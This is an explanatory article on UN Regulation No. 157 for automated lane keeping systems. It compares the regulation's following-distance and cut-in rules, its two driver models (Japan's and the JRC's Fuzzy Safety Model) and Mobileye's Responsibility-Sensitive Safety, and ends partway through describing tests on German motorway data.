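# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping

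## What the regulation requires and why it needs a model of a driver

UN Regulation No. 157 is an international rule for approving vehicles with an Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), which steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways without further input once the driver has activated it. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted it in June 2020 as the first international regulation for approving an automated driving system. The system must avoid every collision that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. Applying this requirement means working out which collisions those are, so the regulation's guidance offers two mathematical models of a driver. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is an alternative to these models.

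### Type approval and Level 3

Type approval is official certification of a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind the UN's vehicle rules (current text in United Nations, 2016), an approval authority in one country carries out the required checks and declares that a type conforms to a given regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it sells is identical to the approved type. Every other country that applies the same regulation must accept the approval without further testing. An approval from Britain's authority, for instance, is valid in all of them, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval*.

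Under the treaty, technical requirements should also be "performance oriented wherever appropriate and not design-restrictive", and each regulation has to include the test methods that go with them. Vague requirements are a problem under mutual recognition because if one country's engineers interpret "safe" more loosely than another's, the stricter country still has to accept the other's approvals.

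Ordinary lane-keeping aids warn a driver who drifts, or nudge the car back between the lines. An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) temporarily takes over all guidance of the vehicle in certain situations, according to BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. This is Level 3 on SAE's scale of driving automation, which means that the system drives within set limits and a human must take over on request. The current text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) confines the system to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The driver must stay belted in the seat, and the car must keep checking, from signs such as blinking or head movement, that the driver is available.

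When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car begins stopping by itself. Except in a severe failure, it waits at least ten seconds after the demand began before doing so. Ten seconds is a reasonable time for a person to put down a phone and look at the road, but when another car swerves into the lane, the emergency is over in a second or two. The system has to handle that emergency alone, so the regulation has to specify how well it must do so.

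The regulation dates from 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, which now lists 57 parties. GlobalAutoRegs (2020), a site that tracks vehicle rules, recorded 42 votes in favour, none against and one abstention. The first version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covered only passenger cars and capped the speed at 60 km/h, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. An amendment extended it to heavy vehicles in June 2022. A larger revision, the "01 series of amendments", came into force on 4 January 2023, according to the version history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. It raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, though a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop. In June 2026 the World Forum adopted global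 rules for fully autonomous driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first of their kind.

### The duty to avoid preventable collisions

Paragraph 5.1.1 of the United Nations text sets out the core duty that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The next sentence is broader. It requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another one, with no exception for collisions that are somebody else's fault.

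That breadth matters because much of the danger on a motorway comes from other people's driving. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues expect the riskiest case for an ALKS to be a reckless cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves from the next lane into the space ahead. They work at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and one of the two driver models is theirs.

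An ALKS vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 10 km/h in the next lane pulls across in front of it. Any alert driver could brake in time if the gap were 60 metres, but no driver or machine could if it were three metres. A requirement to avoid both collisions would be impossible to meet, and a regulation that excused both because the other driver was at fault would be worthless. The regulation therefore needs a cutoff between the two gaps, but the phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" does not define one.

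Where no more specific rule applies, paragraph 5.2.7 of the regulation requires the system to perform at least at the level at which "a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks". Annex 3, which gives guidance on critical traffic situations, divides scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones according to how such a driver performs in simulation.

The simulation is needed because the phrase alone doesn't specify how soon a careful driver notices a car drifting over, how long the driver's foot takes to reach the brake, or how hard it presses. Two competent engineers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same cut-in. A driver model sets these values as numbers. The tester enters the two speeds, the gap and the sideways speed of the intruding car, and runs the simulation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the ALKS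 must avoid the crash too.

This makes the human driver the minimum standard, and under Annex 3 an ALKS is expected to avoid some collisions that a human could not prevent. The system must not switch itself off even when a collision is unavoidable. However, the models have only modest legal weight. In the 2021 version, manufacturers had to demonstrate compliance "by taking guidance from" the annexed driver model, whereas under the 01 series the models "may be taken as guidance".

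### Four ways to regulate safety

A regulator could have taken a different approach, and Mattas and colleagues set out four options. The most direct is an overall safety target, such as a maximum rate of fatal accidents, which the developer must prove the system meets. Policymakers would like this best because it is what they care about, but the proof is hard to obtain. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 3.4 million hours, and Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate that 100 test vehicles would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that they were safer. A change to the software could mean starting again. A more manageable version sets the target over a fixed list of traffic scenarios. The system is tested in each, and the results are weighted by how often each scenario occurs.

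The remaining options involve no safety target. A performance requirement specifies which scenarios the vehicle must handle without a collision and leaves the manufacturer to decide how. An operational requirement specifies how the vehicle must drive, for example what gap it must keep.

Performance requirements give developers a clear design goal and are fairly easy for authorities to check. But passing them is weak evidence about road safety, because it doesn't show how many accidents the system will prevent compared with a human driver. Mattas and colleagues warn that if the thresholds are arbitrary, the regulation may become a "procrustean bed" that forces every design to fit unsuitable requirements. They think this danger is greater with operational requirements, which restrict the design directly and can lock in driving that is bad for safety or traffic flow.

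Regulation No. 157 relies mainly on performance requirements, in keeping with the preference in the 1958 Agreement, and adds a few operational ones. Its rules on following distance and cut-ins show the difference.

### The following-distance table

Paragraph 5.2.3.3 of UN Regulation No. 157 requires the ALKS to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h. This distance is the ALKS vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap that increases with speed.

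| Speed (km/h) | Cars and light vans: time gap (s) | Cars and light vans: distance (m) | Heavier vehicles: time gap (s) | Heavier vehicles: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

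This is an operational requirement because it applies to how the vehicle drives even when there is no danger. Above 60 km/h the table does not apply, and the system must follow the minimum distances in the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. The same approved system can therefore keep different distances in different countries. The approval papers include a form on which the manufacturer declares the countries where the system has passed an assessment against local traffic rules.

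The gap also helps the ALKS meet the requirement to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. If that vehicle cuts in and leaves less than the minimum distance, this requirement does not apply until the ALKS has restored the distance. The ALKS must do so at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency.

### The cut-in formula

For the cut-in itself, paragraph 5.2.5.2 sets a threshold in terms of time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. The ALKS must avoid the collision when

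$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, in metres per second. The measurement takes place at a defined moment, when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Two conditions apply. The intruding car must hold a steady speed lower than that of the ALKS vehicle, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the moment of measurement.

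The formula follows from elementary braking physics. Mattas and colleagues explain that its two constants reflect the vehicle's braking, which should be able to reach 6 m/s² or more, and the 0.35 seconds an automated vehicle needs to perceive the danger and build up that braking. During the delay, the gap shrinks by 0.35 times the closing speed. During braking, it shrinks further by the square of the closing speed divided by twice the deceleration. Dividing the sum of these two distances by the closing speed gives a time in seconds, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

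When a car travelling at 60 km/h meets one cutting in at 10 km/h, the closing speed is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The gap shrinks by 4.9 metres during the delay and 16.1 metres during braking, so the critical gap is about 20.9 metres and the critical TTC is 1.51 seconds. Under the formula, the ALKS must avoid a collision if the slow car crosses the line 22 metres ahead, but not if it crosses 19 metres ahead. Both distances are well below the 26.7 metres that the ALKS was supposed to keep, which is why the following-distance rule needs its allowance for cut-ins. In their simulations of speeds up to 60 km/h, Mattas and colleagues found this pair of speeds the most challenging, so it makes a good test case for comparing models.

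The critical gap grows quickly with closing speed. With the ALKS vehicle at 130 km/h and the intruder at 40 km/h, the closing speed is 25 m/s, the time-to-collision threshold is 2.43 seconds and the gap is nearly 61 metres.

The 0.35 seconds in this formula is a machine's delay, not a human's, and the calculation starts only when the other car is already over the line. A person who sees a car edging sideways in slow traffic may well ease off before then. Paragraph 5.1.1.2 requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that cut in but does not quantify it. The formula also does not cover a car that swerves in too fast to be visible for 0.72 seconds, a car that brakes after moving across, or a vehicle ahead that leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. These cases have to be judged by the general standard of the competent and careful driver, together with the driver models.

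### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS was developed for a different purpose, to give engineers a definition of safe driving that they could verify mathematically, without driving billions of test miles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their starting point was the "duty of care" in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They pointed out that no car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, because a car hemmed in on every side cannot escape if a neighbouring car drives into it. They sought instead to guarantee that an automated car will never cause an accident, and will be cautious enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of other drivers.

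On a motorway, the rules use two safe distances, one lengthwise and one sideways. As Mattas and colleagues summarise them, a situation is safe as long as the car keeps at least one of the two. A car can safely drive level with another in the next lane if there is enough room between them, but it is in danger if it follows too closely in the same lane. Once both distances are too short, the car must make a proper response, which depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the car must brake. If it was the sideways distance, as in a cut-in, the car must first stop any sideways movement of its own towards the other vehicle, then brake if that isn't enough.

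Mattas and colleagues class RSS as an operational requirement because its rules prescribe how a car should drive. They also saw that RSS could be used, like a driver model, to sort scenarios into preventable and unpreventable, by simulating a car that obeys the rules in a range of cut-ins and noting which ones end in a crash.

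## The two driver models in the regulation's guidance

Annex 3 of UN Regulation No. 157 contains two driver models, neither of which is based on RSS. Japan supplied "Performance model 1", usually known as the competent and careful driver model, and the JRC supplied "Performance model 2", the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). Both drivers can brake but not steer. The JRC's driver brakes earlier and more gently than Japan's, which waits for an emergency and then brakes hard.

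### Scope and legal force

The United Nations text applies the models to cut-ins and two other scenarios. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may reveal a stopped car. In the deceleration scenario, the vehicle ahead stays in the lane but brakes suddenly. Testers can add conditions such as a slippery or curved road to any of the three scenarios.

The annex is inconsistent about how binding the models are. In its opening paragraph, the conditions for avoiding a collision "are determined by two possible performance models", but a later paragraph provides only that "guidance can be taken" from them. The wording also differs for the parameter values, which "should be used" for Japan's model and "shall be used" for the FSM.

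On the most natural reading, an authority may use either model or neither, but anyone who uses the FSM must keep its listed values. Otherwise a manufacturer could enter a slower reaction time and have a preventable crash classified as unpreventable. Annex 3 has no rule for cases where the two models give different results, so one authority could treat a cut-in as preventable and another could treat the same cut-in as unpreventable. The binding cut-in formula limits this inconsistency because it applies whichever model an authority prefers.

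### Japan's competent and careful driver

Cars drift slightly within their lanes, so the simulated driver ignores a neighbouring car until its centre leaves the "wandering zone", which extends 0.375 metres either side of the middle of its lane. From that point, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road.

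The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. In the earlier example, with the ALKS vehicle at 60 km/h and the intruder at 10 km/h, two seconds corresponds to a gap of 27.8 metres. If the gap is larger, the driver does not make an emergency stop, even though the intruder is already moving across.

At this closing speed, the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres during perception, 10.4 metres during the reaction, and about 16.8 metres while braking builds up and removes the speed difference. The driver therefore needs a gap of nearly 33 metres when the slow car leaves its wandering zone.

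These delays stay the same however fast the other car moves sideways. In the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves less than 0.6 metres, but one swerving at 1.5 m/s moves 1.7 metres. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, most of the swerving car is over the line before the simulated driver brakes.

Implementations of the model also differ. Mattas and colleagues describe the perception stage as a fixed sideways distance of 0.72 metres, but in the current annex the distance is the sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 seconds. The two agree only when the intruder moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. If it drifts more slowly, the fixed distance makes the modelled driver react later, so results from different studies of this model may not be fully comparable.

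In the other two scenarios, the driver starts two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The driver's response time starts when that vehicle leaves its wandering zone or brakes harder than 5 m/s². According to the annex's data sheets for speeds up to 60 km/h, a driver at this distance can avoid hitting any stationary vehicle revealed by a cut-out, and can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead if it brakes at up to 1 g. At these speeds, therefore, all of the model's unpreventable crashes result from cut-ins.

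The parameters are precise, but the evidence for them is less clear. Mattas and colleagues credit the developers with "extensive empirical observations". But Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the values. They refer readers to a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association for background. In his doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), Olleja writes that the data appear to come from a small sample of drivers in a Japanese driving simulator. He sees no direct link between that sample and competence or care.

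### The JRC's Fuzzy Safety Model

Mattas and colleagues thought a good driver should often be able to avoid the emergency. They cite a study of two hundred cut-ins in Shanghai in which drivers predicted danger and took preventive action. Japan's model leaves out this anticipation. They also wanted a model that could show both whether a crash was avoidable and how hard it was to avoid. For this they used fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly unsafe, with a value between 0 and 1.

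In a cut-in, the FSM first makes a lateral check. The other vehicle must be ahead, slower than the ALKS vehicle and moving towards it. It must also be on course to arrive before the ALKS vehicle has passed:

$$\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{v_{\text{lat}}} < \frac{d + L_{\text{ego}} + L_{\text{other}}}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{other}}} + 0.1\ \text{s}$$

The left-hand side is the sideways distance between the vehicles divided by the other vehicle's sideways speed, which gives the time until their paths overlap. On the right, $d$ is the lengthwise gap between them, $L$ is the length of each vehicle and $v$ is its forward speed. The fraction on the right is the time the ALKS vehicle needs to get completely past the other vehicle.

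If the lateral check finds a risk, the model calculates two measures of danger. The Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) allows for the possibility that the other vehicle will brake as hard as it can. It depends on two distances:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{ego}}\tau + \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2b_{\text{comf}}} - \frac{v_{\text{other}}^2}{2b_{\text{other}}} + d_1$$

$$d_{\text{unsafe}} = v_{\text{ego}}\tau + \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2b_{\text{max}}} - \frac{v_{\text{other}}^2}{2b_{\text{other}}}$$

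Here $\tau$ is the reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and $d_1$ is the two metres that should remain when both vehicles have stopped. The ALKS vehicle's comfortable braking, $b_{\text{comf}}$, is 4 m/s² and its maximum, $b_{\text{max}}$, is 6 m/s². The other vehicle's maximum, $b_{\text{other}}$, is 7 m/s². At the safe distance, comfortable braking would be enough to stop behind the other vehicle. At the unsafe distance, only maximum braking would do. Between them, the metric rises in a straight line:

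$$\text{PFS} = \frac{d_{\text{safe}} + d_1 - d}{d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

It stays at 0 for larger gaps and at 1 for smaller ones.

The Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS) covers the more immediate danger of a crash even if the other vehicle keeps its present speed. Its two distances are

$$D_{\text{safe}} = d_{\text{new}} + \frac{(v_{\text{next}} - v_{\text{other}})^2}{2b_{\text{comf}}}, \qquad D_{\text{unsafe}} = d_{\text{new}} + \frac{(v_{\text{next}} - v_{\text{other}})^2}{2b_{\text{max}}}$$

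where $d_{\text{new}}$ is the amount by which the gap shrinks during the reaction time and $v_{\text{next}}$ is the ALKS vehicle's speed at the end of it, assuming constant acceleration. (A separate expression covers cases where the ALKS vehicle would already have slowed to the other vehicle's speed by then.) The metric again runs from 0 to 1 between the two distances:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{D_{\text{safe}} - d}{D_{\text{safe}} - D_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

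The two metrics then set the braking, $b$:

$$b = \begin{cases} \text{PFS} \times b_{\text{comf}} & \text{if CFS} = 0 \\ b_{\text{comf}} + \text{CFS} \times (b_{\text{max}} - b_{\text{comf}}) & \text{if CFS} > 0 \end{cases}$$

The brakes respond after the 0.75-second reaction time and build up at the same rate as in Japan's model.

In the 60 and 10 km/h example, PFS rises above 0 once the gap falls below 50.7 metres. The table shows the braking required under each model at different gaps. These values apply when the ALKS vehicle hasn't yet slowed down, the FSM's lateral check has found a risk, and the Japanese driver's perception and reaction times have passed.

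| Gap (m) | TTC (s) | PFS | CFS | FSM braking (m/s²) | Japanese model's braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 3.24 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.88 | 0.79 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 35 | 2.52 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.16 | 1 | 0.56 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 25 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

The JRC's FSM never brakes as hard as the Japanese model, so any advantage it has comes from braking sooner. When 40 metres remain, the FSM is already slowing at 3.1 m/s², while the Japanese model has not begun to brake.

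The lateral check has no minimum sideways speed, so slow drift can trigger braking when the two vehicles are travelling at similar speeds. Suppose an ALKS vehicle at 130 km/h is 60 metres behind a car doing 110 km/h in the next lane. Both are 4.5 metres long, and they are 1.6 metres apart sideways. If the slower car drifts towards the ALKS vehicle at 0.15 m/s, their paths will overlap in about 10.7 seconds. The ALKS vehicle needs 12.4 seconds to get past, so the check finds a risk. PFS is already 1 at this distance, and the model calls for braking at 4 m/s². Drift at that speed is ordinary, as sideways speed stayed at or below 0.17 m/s in 90% of driving without lane changes in the motorway data Olleja describes in his thesis.

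For cut-outs and sudden braking, the FSM skips the lateral check because the obstacle is already in the lane, and applies the same two metrics to that obstacle. In a cut-out, the simulated driver's reaction time cannot begin until the departing vehicle has left the 0.375-metre wandering zone, so the driver cannot react to an obstacle still hidden by the vehicle ahead.

### Grading the difficulty of track tests

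An approval authority can run only a limited number of track tests, and a system might pass them all if they were easy. Annex 5 therefore requires the authority to decide how it will grade difficulty, and to include difficult cases and unavoidable collisions where they exist. For unavoidable collisions, the manufacturer may show by documents or testing that the system does not unreasonably change its control strategy. An appendix gives a grading method based on each driver model, again as guidance.

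| Method | Easiest grade | Middle grade | Hardest avoidable grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese model, all scenarios | Braking below 5 m/s² is enough | None | Braking below 5 m/s² is not enough |
| FSM, cut-in | PFS at most 0.85 | PFS above 0.85 and CFS below 0.9 | CFS at least 0.9 |
| FSM, cut-out or deceleration | PFS of 0 | PFS above 0 and CFS below 0.5 | CFS at least 0.5 |

Under the Japanese method, a collision is unavoidable if braking at 7.6 m/s² cannot prevent it. Under the FSM method, the braking rule determines the grades. In a cut-in, a PFS of 0.85 corresponds to braking at 3.4 m/s², and a CFS of 0.9 corresponds to 5.8 m/s², close to the model's limit. The extra grade lets a tester distinguish a cut-in that requires firm braking from one that leaves almost no margin.

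The JRC has since tried this grading in a series of cut-in tests. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) report that the tests were feasible and that the FSM effectively sorted preventable cut-ins by difficulty. They also see uses for it beyond Regulation No. 157. These results support using the FSM to plan tests, though several of the researchers had also developed the model. Establishing whether its simulated driver behaves like a careful person would still require a comparison with real drivers in danger.

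### Replaying real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman made that comparison for cut-ins. They used data from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. They selected near-crashes in which a slower vehicle had moved abruptly into the driver's lane and the driver had avoided it by braking. An earlier project had narrowed 685 events to 51. They removed those with hidden vehicles, poor video or no clear start to the braking, which left 38.

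For each event, the team marked the other vehicle's position by hand in the video and reconstructed its path. They removed the human driver's response from the moment deceleration reached 0.2 m/s² and let the car continue at a constant speed until one of the models braked. The other vehicle always followed its original path. If the car never braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

Japan's model braked in 34 events, and in 27 of those it started later than the human had. The median delay was half a second, and the model crashed in three events. It never braked in the remaining four events, in three of them because the time to collision was above two seconds, but none of the four ended in a crash.

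The FSM braked much earlier and never crashed. It started braking before the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds across all 38. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that Japan's model "seems to be neither competent nor careful", and that the FSM may be overly careful. All three crashes involved a vehicle moving sideways relatively fast, which is consistent with the fixed delays in Japan's model. They recommend adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the time until the vehicles' paths overlap sideways, and testing both against crashes and near-crashes as well as ordinary driving.

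If a model crashes where ordinary drivers do not, it classes preventable collisions as unpreventable and sets the standard too low. Early braking is harder to judge. The FSM only classifies scenarios and doesn't carry passengers, so its early braking is a problem when it changes the classification. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that drifts slightly within its lane and, a second or two later, swerves across. The FSM might already have slowed down because of the drift, while a careful human would have ignored it and been unable to avoid the crash. The regulation would then require more than human performance. The 38 events can't show how often this happens, because the human drivers avoided a collision in every one.

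That selection also affects the case against Japan's model. Since the human drivers' record was perfect from the start, a model could only match it or do worse, and three crashes are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The evidence on timing is stronger because it comes from many more events. Even so, the study covers only cut-ins on American roads and excludes drivers who steered away or whom the database recorded as distracted. Some of the video was poor, and the researchers assumed that each driver braked because of the vehicle cutting in.

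It is also unclear how careful these drivers were. Two-thirds were under 35, and the near-crashes in the database were identified largely by harsh braking or swerving, which a more careful driver might not have needed. In the preprint *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), the same researchers judged that the sample was probably closer to average drivers, or even worse ones, than to competent and careful ones. If so, a careful model should brake earlier than these drivers did. That would make the Japanese model's delay a more serious flaw and justify some of the FSM's earlier braking, though hardly its braking for a car two lanes away.

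Olleja extended this work in his thesis, which describes a way to detect a lane change from sideways speed as well as position, with a threshold of 0.15 m/s. This threshold worked better in real lane changes than the others he and his colleagues tried, but it still produced some false alarms, so it would not entirely eliminate the FSM's oversensitivity. Olleja also objects to the word "guidance". He warns that because its meaning is unclear, developers may treat the models as the target and assume that a system is good enough once it outperforms them.

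## How RSS works as a test of preventable collisions

The two models in Annex 3 describe how a person reacts to danger, while RSS starts from the distance a car needs to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. In their 2022 study, the JRC researchers turned this rule into another simulated driver and compared it with the FSM, Japan's model and the cut-in formula. The RSS driver avoided every collision that real drivers had avoided, but it crashed in some slow cut-ins where it could have avoided the collision just by keeping its speed.

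### The two safe distances

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the safe lengthwise distance by a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up during that time, but it then brakes until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars do not touch:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \right]_+$$

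$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at $b_f$ or less. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Mattas and colleagues used a response time of 0.75 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars. The table applies these values to an ALKS vehicle travelling at 60 km/h.

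| Part of the formula | Car ahead at 10 km/h (m) | Car ahead at 60 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the response at the present speed | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Extra distance from speeding up during the response | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Braking distance from the higher speed | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −0.6 | −23.1 |
| Safe distance | 42.5 | 20.0 |

A fast car ahead also needs room to stop, so the safe distance behind it is much shorter. When both cars travel at 60 km/h, that distance is 20.0 metres, less than the 26.7 metres in the regulation's following-distance table. However, RSS requires a response below 20.0 metres, so a car following at exactly that distance would have to react whenever the car ahead slowed slightly. The JRC therefore made its RSS driver follow from further back, so that the gap would still be safe after the car ahead had braked hard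 for 0.75 seconds. At 60 km/h, the driver's following distance is 32.5 metres, more than the regulation requires.

The result also depends heavily on the parameters. If the front car might brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the safe distance at equal speeds of 60 km/h rises from 20.0 to 25.8 metres. If there were no limit on its braking, the rear car would have to treat it as standing still and keep 43.2 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow. They wanted regulation to set the parameters, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

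RSS assumes a similar worst case for the sideways distance, in which both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time, then brake until their sideways movement stops. The distance is safe if a small margin then remains between them. With the JRC's values of 1 m/s² for sideways acceleration and braking and a margin of 0.3 metres, two cars driving straight need about 1.4 metres between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 2.3 metres.

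A car must respond only when both distances are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car then responds properly, no cars on a multi-lane road will collide. When a situation becomes dangerous, at least one of the distances was still safe just before, and the formula for that distance includes enough room to respond. The cars therefore stop approaching each other before they touch, and the same reasoning applies the next time danger arises. The guarantee fails if a car brakes harder than the parameters allow or does not respond at all, as in a reckless cut-in.

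### From responsibility to preventability

In a typical dangerous cut-in, the sideways distance is the last to become too short. The intruding car must then stop moving sideways, since a car driving straight has no sideways movement to stop. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to crash types catalogued by the US road safety agency, therefore blames the intruder for a collision after an unsafe cut-in.

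Under Regulation No. 157, blame for a collision does not determine whether it was preventable. But RSS also has a rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, which closely resembles the second sentence of the regulation's paragraph 5.1.1. Mobileye calls this a "minimal evasive effort" and expects moderate braking. In the original paper, the car may brake, steer or do both. Its manoeuvre must avoid a collision if the other car carries on as before, and must end with the cars out of danger.

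To use RSS as a classifier, the JRC had to replace this open choice with a fixed response. Its simulated driver checks both distances at every step. If both are too short and the driver's own car is not moving sideways, the driver waits 0.75 seconds and then brakes hard. Deceleration builds up at the same rate as in Japan's model, to the same limit of about 7.6 m/s².

The simulation is necessary because a collision can still be preventable when the gap is shorter than the RSS safe distance. In the cut-in at 60 and 10 km/h, RSS requires a response below 42.5 metres, but a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7.6 m/s² needs only 27.2 metres if the vehicle cutting in keeps its speed. *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a way to generate critical test scenarios, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. Conservative distances help guarantee safety on the road, but they make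 it harder to find dangerous scenarios in which a vehicle could still avoid a collision. The *ScenePilot* method therefore replaces them with distances based on physical limits.

### What RSS shares with the Fuzzy Safety Model

The FSM's proactive metric, PFS, also compares stopping distances. Its "unsafe" distance equals the RSS distance if the rear car does not accelerate during the response and the front car can brake at 7 m/s². In the 60 and 10 km/h example, the RSS distance is 42.5 metres, of which 7.5 metres allow for the rear car accelerating during the response.

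*Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) compares RSS to Gipps' 1981 model of how drivers follow one another. Subtracting one car's stopping distance from another's was therefore an established idea long before RSS or the FSM, so their resemblance does not show that either model came from the other.

The models differ in how they respond once the gap is too short. In the same example, with the intruder already moving across, the RSS driver does nothing at 43 metres but starts an emergency stop at 42. With the regulation's values, the FSM begins to brake gently at 50.7 metres, and its requested deceleration is only 2.6 m/s² at 42.

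### Simulated cut-ins

Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-ins at up to 130 km/h, with sideways speeds from 0.1 to 1.8 m/s. They compared four driver models: RSS, the FSM, Japan's model and one they built from the cut-in formula. The formula and Japan's model gave similar results because both react only in an emergency. RSS and the FSM react earlier, so they avoided collisions with cars that began cutting in slowly from far ahead.

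When the gap was short and the cut-in fast, RSS needed slightly less room than the FSM, partly because the RSS driver could brake at 7.6 m/s² and the FSM at no more than 6 m/s². With the following car at 60 km/h, the car cutting in at 10 km/h and the same reaction time, the weaker braking raises the necessary gap from 27.2 to 29.7 metres.

RSS did worse in slow, close cut-ins, and it alone classed some of them as unpreventable. Suppose a car doing 10 km/h is 20 metres ahead of an ALKS vehicle doing 60 km/h. The cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways, each is 4.5 metres long, and the slower one drifts across at 0.4 m/s. Their paths will overlap in 4 seconds, but the ALKS vehicle needs only 2.1 seconds to get completely past, so they won't collide if it keeps its speed.

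Both distances are shorter than RSS requires, so the RSS driver brakes. After about 2.9 seconds it has slowed to the drifting car's speed, but by then it is partly alongside. When the drifting car reaches it a second later, the two are almost level and collide side to side. The FSM does not brake because its lateral check detects no risk.

Mattas and colleagues attribute these crashes to RSS's conservative behaviour, but the original definitions would not require the car to brake here. Keeping its speed would avoid the collision and take it out of danger, so it would count as a legal evasive manoeuvre, whereas braking into the other car's path would not. The JRC's fixed response is therefore mainly at fault. Anyone using RSS for classification would still have to specify a better response, since the original rules do not say which evasive manoeuvre a car should choose.

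The models differed less in the other two scenarios. When the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, only RSS had any unpreventable cases. These occurred at very high speeds, when that vehicle braked much harder than the 6 m/s² the JRC had assumed. In cut-outs, anticipation could not help because the obstacle was hidden at first. The FSM, RSS and Japan's model all avoided it at 60 km/h, but each crashed in a few cases at higher speeds.

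### Recorded traffic on German motorways

The researchers then tested the models on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drones over motorways near Cologne. They selected 99 severe cut-ins in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less. None of the drivers crashed, so the researchers counted any crash a model produced as an error.

They also tested whether the models reacted when there was no cut-in, using 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes, all of which had stayed within their lane markings. Any braking counted as a false alarm.

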